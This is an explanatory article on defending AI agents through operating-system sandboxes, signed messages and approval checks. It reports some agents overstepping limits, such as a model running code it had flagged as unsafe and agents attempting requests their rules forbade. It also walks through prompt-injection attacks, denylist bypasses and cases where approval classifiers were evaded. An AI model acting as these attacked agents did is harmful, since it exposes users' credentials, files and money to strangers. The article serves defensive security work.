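# Sandboxing AI Agents' Tools and Signing the Messages Between Their Components

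## How an AI agent runs tools and passes messages

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. An action can be a web search, a change to a file or a command on the computer that hosts the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." LLM stands for large language model, and a tool is any function that the model can request by name.

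Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, such as web pages, emails and customers' files, and whoever writes that text can sometimes steer the agents' actions. Computer security offers two defences that do not depend on the model noticing the attack. Operating-system isolation limits what any command the agent runs can reach. Signed, timestamped messages let one part of an agent system check who sent a request, whether anybody altered it in transit and whether it is a copy of an old one.

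A company might handle customer complaints with an agent system made of three components, meaning parts that run separately. An orchestrator reads each ticket and assigns the work. An executor runs code that the model writes, such as code to add up the charges in a customer's spreadsheet. A payments component issues refunds. A ticket about a double charge then arrives with a spreadsheet attached. Below the figures, the spreadsheet contains instructions for any model that reads it to search the computer for passwords and refund a large sum to an account that is not the customer's.

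### From the model's text to a running process

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says that the model never runs anything on its own. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, runs the tools. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of agent design by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), describes the harness as the layer that supplies the control logic, constraints and feedback loops.

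The harness begins by sending the model the user's request together with a list of tools. Each entry in the list gives a name, a description in plain prose and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes. If the model's reply includes a tool call, the call arrives as structured data and not as a sentence. For the double charge it might look like this:

```json
{"name": "run_code",
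 "arguments": {"language": "python", "file": "add_up_charges.py"}}
```

The harness reads the tool's name and arguments, performs the operation and adds the output to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which outputs either another tool call or a final answer. In code, this is a short loop that repeats until a reply contains no tool calls.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works the same way. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model replies with a call to a tool named "shell", whose arguments specify a folder and a command to run there that prints the file. Codex runs the command, adds the file's contents to the conversation, labeled with the call's identifier, and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these tool calls.

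Some tools run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic runs web searches this way, and the developer only reads the results. For shell commands and file edits, Anthropic publishes only the schema, and the developer's application executes them. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool-use traffic goes to tools that developers define and run themselves. Whoever deploys the harness therefore usually decides what a tool can access.

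When the executor receives the call above, it starts a new process, a running program with its own memory. The process can do arithmetic unaided, but it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, reach the network or start another program. It makes each request through a system call, which the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* describes as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. To add up a spreadsheet, the process makes one system call to open the file, several to read it and one to write out the total.

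Every process has a numeric user ID and one or more group IDs, and the kernel decides whether the process can access a file largely by comparing these IDs with the file's owner and permissions. A new process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*. So if an employee starts the agent from her own account, the harness and every program it starts run as her. The short script that the model wrote to add up charges can read her documents and any passwords or keys she keeps in files. It can also overwrite her work and, on an ordinary machine, open connections to the outside. On a server, the agent usually runs under a service's account instead of a person's, so the script can access whatever the service can, which for a support system probably includes customer records.

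The kernel's check doesn't depend on who chose the command. A command the employee typed and one a model generated reach the kernel as the same system call with the same numbers attached. This decades-old design relies on the assumption that the programs a person starts act on that person's behalf. An agent strains that assumption because the harness may be trustworthy while the commands it runs come from someone else.

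### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The lines at the bottom of the spreadsheet are an example.

The attack is possible because the model receives its input as one sequence. In the usual design, as Pirch and colleagues describe it, the harness builds an opening prompt from the agent's standing instructions, its stored memories, the descriptions of its tools and the session history, then adds the user's request. It appends every later tool result to the same sequence. When the orchestrator reads the attachment, the attacker's lines therefore join the company's instructions and the customer's complaint in that sequence. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context.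 They compare this to an operating system that fails to keep one program's memory separate from another's.

In the prompts that Bolin describes, each item has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles rank from "system" at the top through "developer" and "user" to "assistant". But a model that usually prefers the higher-ranked instruction will not necessarily do so every time. Many agents also come with instruction files containing warnings about injected text, but as Pirch and colleagues point out, only the model applies those warnings, so text that arrives later can override them.

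If the orchestrator's model follows the attacker's instructions, its next output is an ordinary tool call, with a real tool's name and arguments that fit the schema. The harness cannot detect from the call's form that the instructions came from a spreadsheet.

Rashidi's (2026) survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, distinguishes prompt injection, which concerns what a model is persuaded to decide, from execution security, which concerns what happens once that decision reaches the operating system. Rashidi argues that a well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing limits its actions, and that an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the execution layer blocks the action. The second claim holds for the password search, since adding up charges never requires it and a rule can forbid it outright. Blocking is much less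 useful against the refund, because the payments component exists to issue refunds and a general rule against them could not stay in force.

### Components and the messages between them

Companies tend to split systems like this support system into separate parts rather than build them as single programs, because different teams own different parts and because the part that moves money should not be the part that opens attachments. The parts then need a way to exchange requests, and two open protocols now handle much of that exchange.

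The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects an application to tool servers, programs that offer tools for a model to use. In the release announcement for the current version, its maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The application first requests a list of the server's tools and passes their descriptions to the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the server a message with the tool's name and arguments, and the server does the work and returns the result. The harness translates in both directions between the model and the server, which never contact each other directly.

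A tool server can run on the same machine as the application or elsewhere. For local servers, the specification offers a transport called stdio. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the application launches the server as a subprocess and that the two exchange messages, one per line, over the subprocess's standard input and output. Because the server inherits the application's IDs, it normally has all the permissions of the person who started the application. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* treats a malicious local server as already having arbitrary code execution, because somebody ran it, and warns that the transport "is not a sandbox". A sandbox is an execution environment in which something outside the program enforces limits on it. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to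 enforce their own limits. A user can therefore have the sandbox switched on and still be running tools outside it.

Remote servers receive their requests over HTTP. Until July 2026, an MCP connection opened with a handshake that set up a session. The current version dropped both. Each request now carries the protocol version, the client software's identity and a list of its capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. This makes large deployments easier to run, but a server has to judge each request by what comes with it. Model Context Protocol gives an example in which the client's identity consists of an application name and version number that the client fills in itself. These alone don't prove who is calling, so the request also has to include credentials that do.

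The specification in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show the user the arguments before sending them. Reviewing every call is hard to keep up when one request sets off hundreds. A study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, cited by Rashidi, found that users routinely have to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly stopping to approve its actions.

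A2A, short for Agent2Agent, covers a different relationship. MCP lets an agent use a tool, and A2A lets one agent delegate work to another. Google published it in April 2025; version 1.0 froze in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, as Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, recounts. The protocol defines four objects:

- an agent card, a public file that lists an agent's abilities, its network address and the credentials it expects from callers
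- a task, which is one piece of delegated work and has its own identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed"
- a message, which carries text, files or structured data
- an artifact, which is whatever the task produced.

Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, illustrate the division of labour between MCP and A2A with a restaurant. The manager's agent uses MCP to look up what is in the storeroom, and A2A to ask a supplier's agent for an ingredient. The exchange may take several rounds, and the supplier's agent may propose a substitute or call tools of its own that the manager's agent never sees. A2A is designed for this opacity, so the client gets the card, a task identifier and the task's successive states, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plan.

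The card is text from a stranger and usually goes into the client model's context, so an attacker can hide instructions in it, just as in a spreadsheet. Its publisher can sign it so that clients can detect changes. Ghumare (2026) stresses in the second part of *A2A v1.0* that the client still has to decide separately whether to trust the organisation that signed it.

In the support system, the executor is a local tool server on the orchestrator's machine. The payments component belongs to the finance department and runs elsewhere, so refund requests travel to it over the network. Each request specifies an amount, an account and a ticket. The payments component can't read the ticket itself, the attachment or the orchestrator's context, so it has to act on the message alone.

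### Two boundaries and some older principles

The hostile spreadsheet can do its damage across either of two boundaries. The password search crosses the boundary between a process and the machine it runs on, and the fraudulent refund request crosses the boundary between components when it passes from the orchestrator to the payments component. Both boundaries and the ideas for guarding them are much older than language models.

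Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): every program should run with only the privileges its job requires. The script that adds up charges needs one spreadsheet, but by default it can access everything its user owns. The paper also sets out the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives similar advice for tools that store information between calls. If a server gives out an identifier for, say, a shopping basket, it should check the caller's authorization each time the identifier comes back, because the identifier is only a name.

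Checks also need to run where an attacker cannot reach them. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed input. An attacker who took over the input-processing code would be well placed to bypass the file checks.

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) is about how to stop a program that handles private data from passing that data to anyone but its caller. Confinement matters at least as much as file permissions for the password search, because a stolen password is of little use to the attacker until it leaves the machine.

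The refund most closely resembles a problem Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which a trusted program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's program was a compiler with permission to write in a system directory. A user named the billing file in that directory as the place for some output, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records, which the user could not have changed directly. *Why MCP security is different* describes the same pattern in tool servers that hold high privileges and cannot tell which user a request comes from. Credentials on each request can reduce that problem, but they would not help with the spreadsheet, because the refund request comes from the orchestrator, which has genuine credentials and the power to request refunds even though the spreadsheet's author has no power to issue them.

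## How text in a prompt becomes a command on the computer

The attacker who wrote the hostile spreadsheet wants to run a password search on the company's machine but has no account there. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that such an attacker needs only a place to put text that the agent will later read, not access to the user's conversation with the agent.

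The text can then turn into a running process in several ways. If the agent has a shell tool, the text can lead the model to call it with the attacker's command. If the agent works on other people's software, it may install a hostile project or run its scripts as a normal part of the job. Some tools that look harmless, such as a hotel search, build program code from their arguments, so a search term can run as code even if the agent has no shell.

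### Agents with a shell tool

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured how often injected instructions get GitHub Copilot and Cursor, two widely used coding assistants, to run commands. They hid the instructions in rule files, which hold coding conventions and which developers often download from strangers. Each instruction was to perform some operation "for debugging purposes" before starting the user's task. The operations came from an open library of tests that security teams use to imitate real intrusions. The 314 variants ranged from listing system details to stealing credentials. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the assistant and the model behind it.

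The set-up favoured the attacker. The researchers switched on automatic execution, so nobody approved the commands, and a rule file, unlike a cell in a customer's spreadsheet, is meant to hold instructions for the assistant. The models, including Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well over a year old.

Commercial review doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on two proprietary agents. One agent diagnosed bugs reported on GitHub. Anyone who could open a bug report could write text for the agent to read, and could format it to be invisible on the page the repository's owner saw. The agent's terminal tool accepted only approved commands, but some of those can start other programs, and the testers used them to take control of the container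 the agent ran in. From there they could reach copies of other repositories that the service handled.

The other product let users build chatbots equipped with a Python interpreter. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the hosting environment, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote it and ran it anyway.

### Agents that run a project's own scripts

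A coding agent is supposed to run scripts and install packages, so an attacker may not have to inject a command. Making a hostile script look like part of the agent's task can be enough.

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, published in July 2026, demonstrates this with agents doing security reviews. The researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a script, presented as a security check, that started a malicious program. They disguised the program as the compiled version of harmless source code and recommended the script in the project's README file. They asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test the project's security. Both agents read the README, inspected the script and ran it. The researchers had written the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged against two newer Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and against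 OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 sometimes detected that the program did not match its supposed source, but the agent still ran it.

The result has limits, several of which The Hacker News (2026) describes. Both agents were in optional modes where a classifier, not a person, approves most commands. The script ran without a sandbox, and nobody has reported such an attack outside the laboratory. AI Now Institute repeated the attack many times but gives no success rate. It also mentions that Claude Code stopped a cruder attack, in which the maintainer of a testing library had planted an instruction to delete code.

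Hostile code can also arrive from outside the project. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports on a scan of 6,214 web domains of defence contractors and other large companies. Many such sites publish files for language models to read, and the researchers found 120 that pointed to software packages or domain names nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names and put up packages that would contact their server when run, and the first contact came within an hour. An attacker could do the same without breaking into any of the sites or writing instructions to a model, because the companies' own files already directed agents to the packages.

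### A hotel search that ran Python code

Microsoft found the less obvious kind of flaw, in which a tool turns its argument into code, in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. To demonstrate the flaw (CVE-2026-26030), Microsoft's researchers built an agent that finds hotels. Its `search_hotels` tool took one argument, the city, and searched hotel records held in memory.

When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model outputs a call to `search_hotels` with the city "Paris". The tool first discards the records for other cities, then ranks the remaining ones by how closely they match the request. To do the discarding, Semantic Kernel wrote a short piece of Python as text, pasted the city into it and passed the result to `eval`, a function that runs text as code:

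```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

This defines a small function that takes a record, `x`, and returns true if its city is Paris. Only the two quotation marks separate the city from the surrounding code. If the city contains a quotation mark, the data ends early and Python treats the rest as code. With this template, even a search for hotels in L'Aquila would cause an error. An attacker can choose the text after the quotation mark so that the line stays valid and also runs code of their own. In Microsoft's demonstration, a single prompt made the model pass such a "city", and the calculator opened on the machine running the agent. Researchers conventionally use the calculator because it is harmless, but the attack could have started any other program.

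The framework's developers had anticipated this risk and added safeguards. Before running a filter, Semantic Kernel parsed it into a syntax tree, a breakdown of the code into its parts, and rejected anything that was not a lambda expression, the kind of small function shown above. It then checked the tree against a list of dangerous names, such as those of functions that open files. Finally, it ran the filter with Python's built-in functions removed.

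Requiring a lambda expression excluded very little, because a lambda can contain almost any computation. Removing the built-in functions did not isolate the filter either, because every value in Python links to its type, and types link to one another. Code can start from an ordinary value and follow these links to the machinery that loads modules, including the module that runs system commands. The list of forbidden names should have blocked that path, but it lacked several of the names along it. The search also covered only two of the ways Python code can refer to something, so code could have used even a listed name undetected by writing the reference another way. A denylist like this works only if its authors think of every path, which is unlikely in a language as flexible as Python.

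The fix, in version 1.39.4, mostly specifies what a filter may contain. It permits comparisons, and/or logic, arithmetic, literal values and a few other safe constructs. A filter can call only functions on an approved list, and the only standalone name it can use is its own parameter, `x`. A denylist remains as a fourth layer, to block the attributes that lead from a value to its type. The Paris filter passes all four layers. Code that loads a module fails because it needs to call a function that isn't on the approved list, even if the denylist doesn't cover the names in it. GitHub's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-XJW9-4GW8-4RQX* (2026) reproduces, mentions only the blocking of dangerous attribute names, which on its own would only have extended the denylist that had just failed.

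As Microsoft describes them, the four layers restrict the code that the framework builds from text, but the framework still builds code. A stray quotation mark might therefore still change which hotels match. A tool that compared each record's city directly with the argument, without generating code, would not have that weakness.

MITRE's official record of 19 February 2026, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), rates the flaw critical, with the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker needs only low privileges and no action by another user. Microsoft's *GitHub: CVE-2026-26030* (2026), an entry from 10 March, lists the same ratings for the underlying factors but gives a score of 9.9 and the label "Important". Neither entry lists any known exploitation. The flaw affected only agents that used the in-memory store for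 searches with its default filter. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030*, the repaired version was available on 10 February, nine days before MITRE's record appeared.

### What SQL injection has in common with this, and what is new

Web developers have known about the quotation mark trick, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, a visitor who types a quotation mark followed by SQL can read or change the database. The standard fix is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a fixed query with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as an instruction. Websites now rarely have the flaw, according to David C's 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may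 be worse)*.

In the hotel search, the comparison covers only the tool's flaw. The tool pasted a value into code, and keeping the two separate would have fixed that. But the model had already turned an attacker's instruction into that value. David C argues that this problem may never be fully fixed, because a model takes in instructions and data as one sequence, and training or warning labels only make an attack less likely to work. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after Hardy's confused deputy.

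The model also changes who can reach the vulnerable function. Microsoft's March entry describes the traditional case, an application that lets users submit filter strings over the network. The hotel agent has no field for filter strings. Its user types a sentence, and the model composes the argument. In the demonstration the attacker typed the prompt, but Microsoft says an attacker needs only some influence over the agent's inputs, which a web page or a spreadsheet can provide. Any function the model can call is therefore exposed if the model reads text from outside, so a developer can't find the exposed functions by looking for the ones that accept input from users.

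Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, trace the same pattern through eight classic web vulnerabilities and conclude that the model usually gives the attacker a way to reach an existing flaw rather than creating a new one. They built a web application with an agent inside and tested whether injected text could make its server send requests to addresses the attacker chose. Susceptibility varied substantially across seven models and five scenarios. An attack through a model is therefore less predictable than ordinary SQL injection, where the same input produces the same query every time.

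They also describe chatbots that write whole database queries from a visitor's question. Parameterised queries help little here because the program has no fixed query with a gap to fill. In one documented case, the chatbot's database account could read and change every table, so an outside visitor could too, by asking in plain English. The remedy is to give the account fewer permissions.

### The same flaws in other frameworks

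Similar flaws have been reported in unrelated projects. In February 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes warnings about software flaws, issued *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code*. PandasAI is a library for asking questions about data in ordinary language, and text typed into its chat prompt could run as Python. Underhill's *MS-Agent Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Agents* (2026) reports a flaw that let prompt text reach system commands in MS-Agent, a framework from ModelScope.

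CrewAI, a framework for systems of several agents, had a tool that ran Python inside a Docker container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. According to CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), the tool fell back to a weaker environment inside Python if it could not reach Docker. That environment blocked modules on a denylist, but the list omitted one that lets Python call C functions, and code could use that module to escape. An attacker could exploit this through a prompt or through text that the agent read elsewhere. CrewAI's documentation described the fallback, but the company acknowledged that it happened silently and that users might expect Docker to be enforced throughout. The company first planned to add the missing module to the list, but by May 2026 it had removed the tool and was telling developers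 to use external sandboxes.

Some of these flaws come from how developers use a framework. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant with CrewAI and with Microsoft's AutoGen, then ran the same nine attacks on both versions. It attributes most of the weaknesses to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools that developers had connected, rather than to either framework.

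In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 446 security advisories about one agent, OpenClaw, from a three-and-a-half-month period. Thirty concerned command injection and 16 concerned incomplete denylists. The researchers describe such flaws as ordinary software faults that matter more because the agent has access to the user's files, credentials and shell. Incomplete denylists were among the hardest faults to find automatically. Two standard code scanners each identified the right file in only an eighth of those cases, and agent-specific rules raised that to at most half.

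### How far to trust a model's arguments

Microsoft concludes from Semantic Kernel that a language model is not a security boundary, and that developers must treat every tool argument a model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

The evidence for the claim about boundaries is strong. Models stop some attacks, as Claude Code did with the instruction to delete code, and some models resist better than others. But a boundary has to hold against repeated attempts. Eykholt and colleagues found that the GitHub agent posted detailed feedback even when an injection failed, so an attacker could refine the wording in a private repository before using it on a real target. In some runs of both their tests and the AI Now Institute's, a model detected something wrong but the code still ran.

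The rule about arguments would have prevented both the hotel flaw and CVE-2026-25592, a separate Semantic Kernel flaw that let the model choose where on the host computer a tool saved a file. It would not have prevented a flaw that Microsoft (2026) later described in a development version of AutoGen Studio, a tool for prototyping agents, because the command never passed through an argument that the model had chosen. The model only opened a web page. A script on the page, running in the agent's browser, then contacted a service on the same machine that would start any program named in a request. The maintainers fixed the flaw before it reached a packaged release.

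The rule can also be stricter than necessary. If an agent has read only its own user's request, its arguments deserve about as much trust as the user does. David C reports a more precise principle from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that once a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the support system, the orchestrator would lose the ability to request refunds when it opened a customer's attachment. That would stop the fraudulent refund, but also legitimate ones, unless something other than that model's output could authorize them.

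The defences against a suspect argument depend on the tool. A hotel search can accept any city as plain text, because the worst result is a list of hotels in the wrong place. A refund tool can check that the amount is a number and the account exists, but the attacker's request would pass both checks, so the tool also needs facts from a source other than the model, such as the original charge. With a shell tool, or an executor that runs whatever Python the model writes, the argument is a program. If the developer assumes an attacker wrote it, they must also assume the attacker can already run code on the machine, and the remaining defence is to limit what that code can reach.

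## What a sandbox is and what it can guarantee

Engineers have used the word "sandbox" for several different things. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing* covers ten years of papers from five leading security and operating systems conferences, and finds that only 14 of 101 candidate papers defined the term clearly. Some of those definitions were about isolating a program, and others were about enforcing rules on it. The review combines the two by defining a sandbox as an encapsulation mechanism "used to impose a security policy on software components".

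With AI agents, the confined software may be the attacker's own program, so the definition must also require that the program cannot change or switch off whatever enforces the policy. A sandbox consists of a policy and an enforcer. The policy is a set P of triples (s, o, r), each of which allows a subject s (here, a process) to perform an operation o (such as reading, writing or connecting) on a resource r (such as a file or network address). The enforcer allows an operation only if its triple is in P.

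The executor in the customer-support system only has to add up the charges in a spreadsheet, so its policy can be very small:

| Operation | Resource | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The customer's spreadsheet | Yes |
| Read | Python and its standard libraries | Yes |
| Write | An empty folder for the result | Yes |
| Every other combination | | No |

Under this policy, the password search fails however the attacker writes it. A search command, a Python script and a compiled program all need permission to open the password file, and the enforcer denies it.

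The enforcer also has to satisfy complete mediation, and since the early 1970s security engineers have wanted it to be small enough to analyse and test completely. Much of the practical appeal of a small, simple sandbox is that it is easier to check than the complicated program inside it. Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues made this case in the 1990s in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, which dealt with the programs that web browsers used to process data from the network. Those programs were too complex to be free of bugs, and an adversary could have written the data they read, so the researchers proposed restricting the programs' access to the operating system. A language model that reads strangers' spreadsheets poses much the same risk.

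On an ordinary computer, the kernel usually enforces a sandbox's limits. Limits set there also apply to any process that a command starts. For example, Claude Code's sandbox covers both a command and the scripts and subprocesses it launches, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*.

### Instructions and denylists

Developers also try to restrict agents with written instructions, lists of forbidden commands, human approval and review by a second model, but none of these is a sandbox. Instructions only influence the model's behavior, and the other three usually allow or block a command based on its text, before it runs.

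Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared written instructions with an enforced limit. He put a 278-word rules file in small software projects and gave them to coding agents with permission prompts switched off. Three of the agents also faced situations that gave them a reason to make forbidden requests, such as a service that refused a request while an old route, marked as not for use, remained open. In 90 tests, a gate, which was an ordinary filter with no model in it, stood in front of the service. Agents attempted forbidden requests five times, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every one. In 45 tests with no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service seven times.

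Because of an error in Dhuri's test script, no agent faced those boundaries with the rules file but without the gate, so the experiment can't show how much the file deters violations. It does show that an agent given the rules can still attempt what they forbid. Agents also interpreted the same rules differently. When one rule conflicted with the assigned tasks, three agents followed the tasks and Codex followed the rule, and Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

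The harness enforces a denylist by refusing any command that matches it, but other commands can usually perform the same operation. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a project whose denylist blocked six common commands for viewing files of secret settings. The list missed standard commands for copying and comparing files, which could print the same contents.

To measure how common such gaps are, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode from GitHub and built a tool, ShellSieve. For each command on a standard Linux installation, ShellSieve has a language model read the documentation and propose ways to use the command for one of seven file operations, such as reading, deleting or copying. It tries each proposal in a sandbox. To test reading, for instance, it puts a unique marker in a file and checks whether the command prints the marker.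 If a proposal fails, the model can revise it up to five times.

Chen and Lin call a denylist fragile for an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs the operation but misses at least one other. For each of the seven operations, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block it were fragile. Blocking file reading completely would have taken 217 more commands on average. Anthropic maintains a list for Claude Code that is meant to route commands to a reviewing model if they can run arbitrary code. Even that list left out AWK, a text-processing language that comes with practically every Unix-like system and can start a shell.

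The tool probably missed some bypasses, so the true gaps are likely larger. But Chen and Lin had to use what each list already blocked to infer what its author wanted to block. Some authors may have left out a versatile command on purpose because they needed it for other work, though an attacker can still use it. A sandbox policy avoids the problem because it can restrict access to the file itself, which all of those commands have to open.

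### Approval by people and by classifiers

When neither a denylist nor an allowlist covers a command, the harness typically asks the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so high approval rates alone don't prove that users are careless.

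An experiment that Anthropic describes in the August article is better evidence. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so real users may be more careful. The decline over a session is harder to explain by the lower stakes, and it fits what security researchers call approval fatigue, in which people faced with constant requests stop reading them.

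Attentive users can fail too, because a prompt often doesn't show what a command will do. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, for example, but the script can contain any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the study of 290 misuse reports mentioned earlier, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

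Some developers watch the agent's output instead and interrupt when something looks wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) finds that these developers review approval requests less closely. Watching may catch an agent that slowly drifts from its task, but it is a poor defence against theft because a single command can send out a password before anyone reacts.

The reviewer can also be a model, as in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier examines the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Text injected into a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and neither can the agent's justifications for its actions. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second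 stage reasons about the flagged actions and clears the ones it judges harmless.

The second stage cut false alarms on ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it missed more of the dangerous ones. On 52 real cases of agents going beyond what their users wanted, the full system missed 17%, against 6.6% for the first stage alone. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

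The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on so few real cases, and Anthropic has since improved the system. After two weeks of simulated attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also did far better than the paid testers, blocking 89% of the commands they were shown. It is therefore a good replacement for a tired reviewer, but it still allows some dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox rather than as a substitute for one.

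### What sandboxing does to interruptions

Companies have promoted sandboxes partly as a way to reduce approval fatigue. A command that stays within the policy can run without approval, so the user sees fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

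Both figures measure convenience by counting how often work stops. Neither company's article compares how many attacks succeed with and without the sandbox. A developer could eliminate all the prompts by switching off permission checks, but that would make the agent less safe. The larger figure also doesn't mean that Anthropic's sandbox is better, because one company counted prompts and the other counted stops, and their products ask for approval at different points.

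Convenience can still affect security, because people switch off controls that get in their way. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. A sandbox that rarely interrupts is more likely to stay on. Fewer prompts might also leave users more alert to the remaining ones, although neither company reports testing this. These prompts matter more than most, because a user who approves one without reading it lets that command run outside the sandbox. In Cursor, agents usually request this to reach the internet.

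### The argument for a sandbox and its weak points

The security case for a sandbox rests on three premises:

1. Hostile text can sometimes make the model issue any command its tools accept.
2. Every effect of a command on the computer passes through the enforcer.
3. The policy does not permit access to a particular resource, such as the password files.

If all three premises hold, no command can reach the password files, whatever text the model has read. This includes commands no tester has thought of, which a measured success rate can't cover. The guarantee follows from the second and third premises, and the first explains why the protection is necessary.

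Some recent models resist prompt injection well enough to raise some doubt that the protection is necessary, but attacks that adapt to the model still sometimes succeed. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without permission checks. In the same tests, 19% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access. However, the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would tune them against the current model. On another benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

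An attacker may also get a user to deliver the instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. Most of the prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would work in such a case. By August it had also designed its classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, but that rule works only when the classifier correctly identifies what a command does.

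The second premise fails when something runs outside the sandbox. Tool servers often do, as in Codex's handling of MCP. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the limits, so a successful prompt injection or a careless approval can let a command run without them. Three flaws reported to Anthropic between mid-2025 and January 2026 had a related cause. Claude Code processed a project folder's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and in the simplest case those settings could start the attacker's code. Anthropic fixed them by delaying that processing until the user had agreed to trust the folder.

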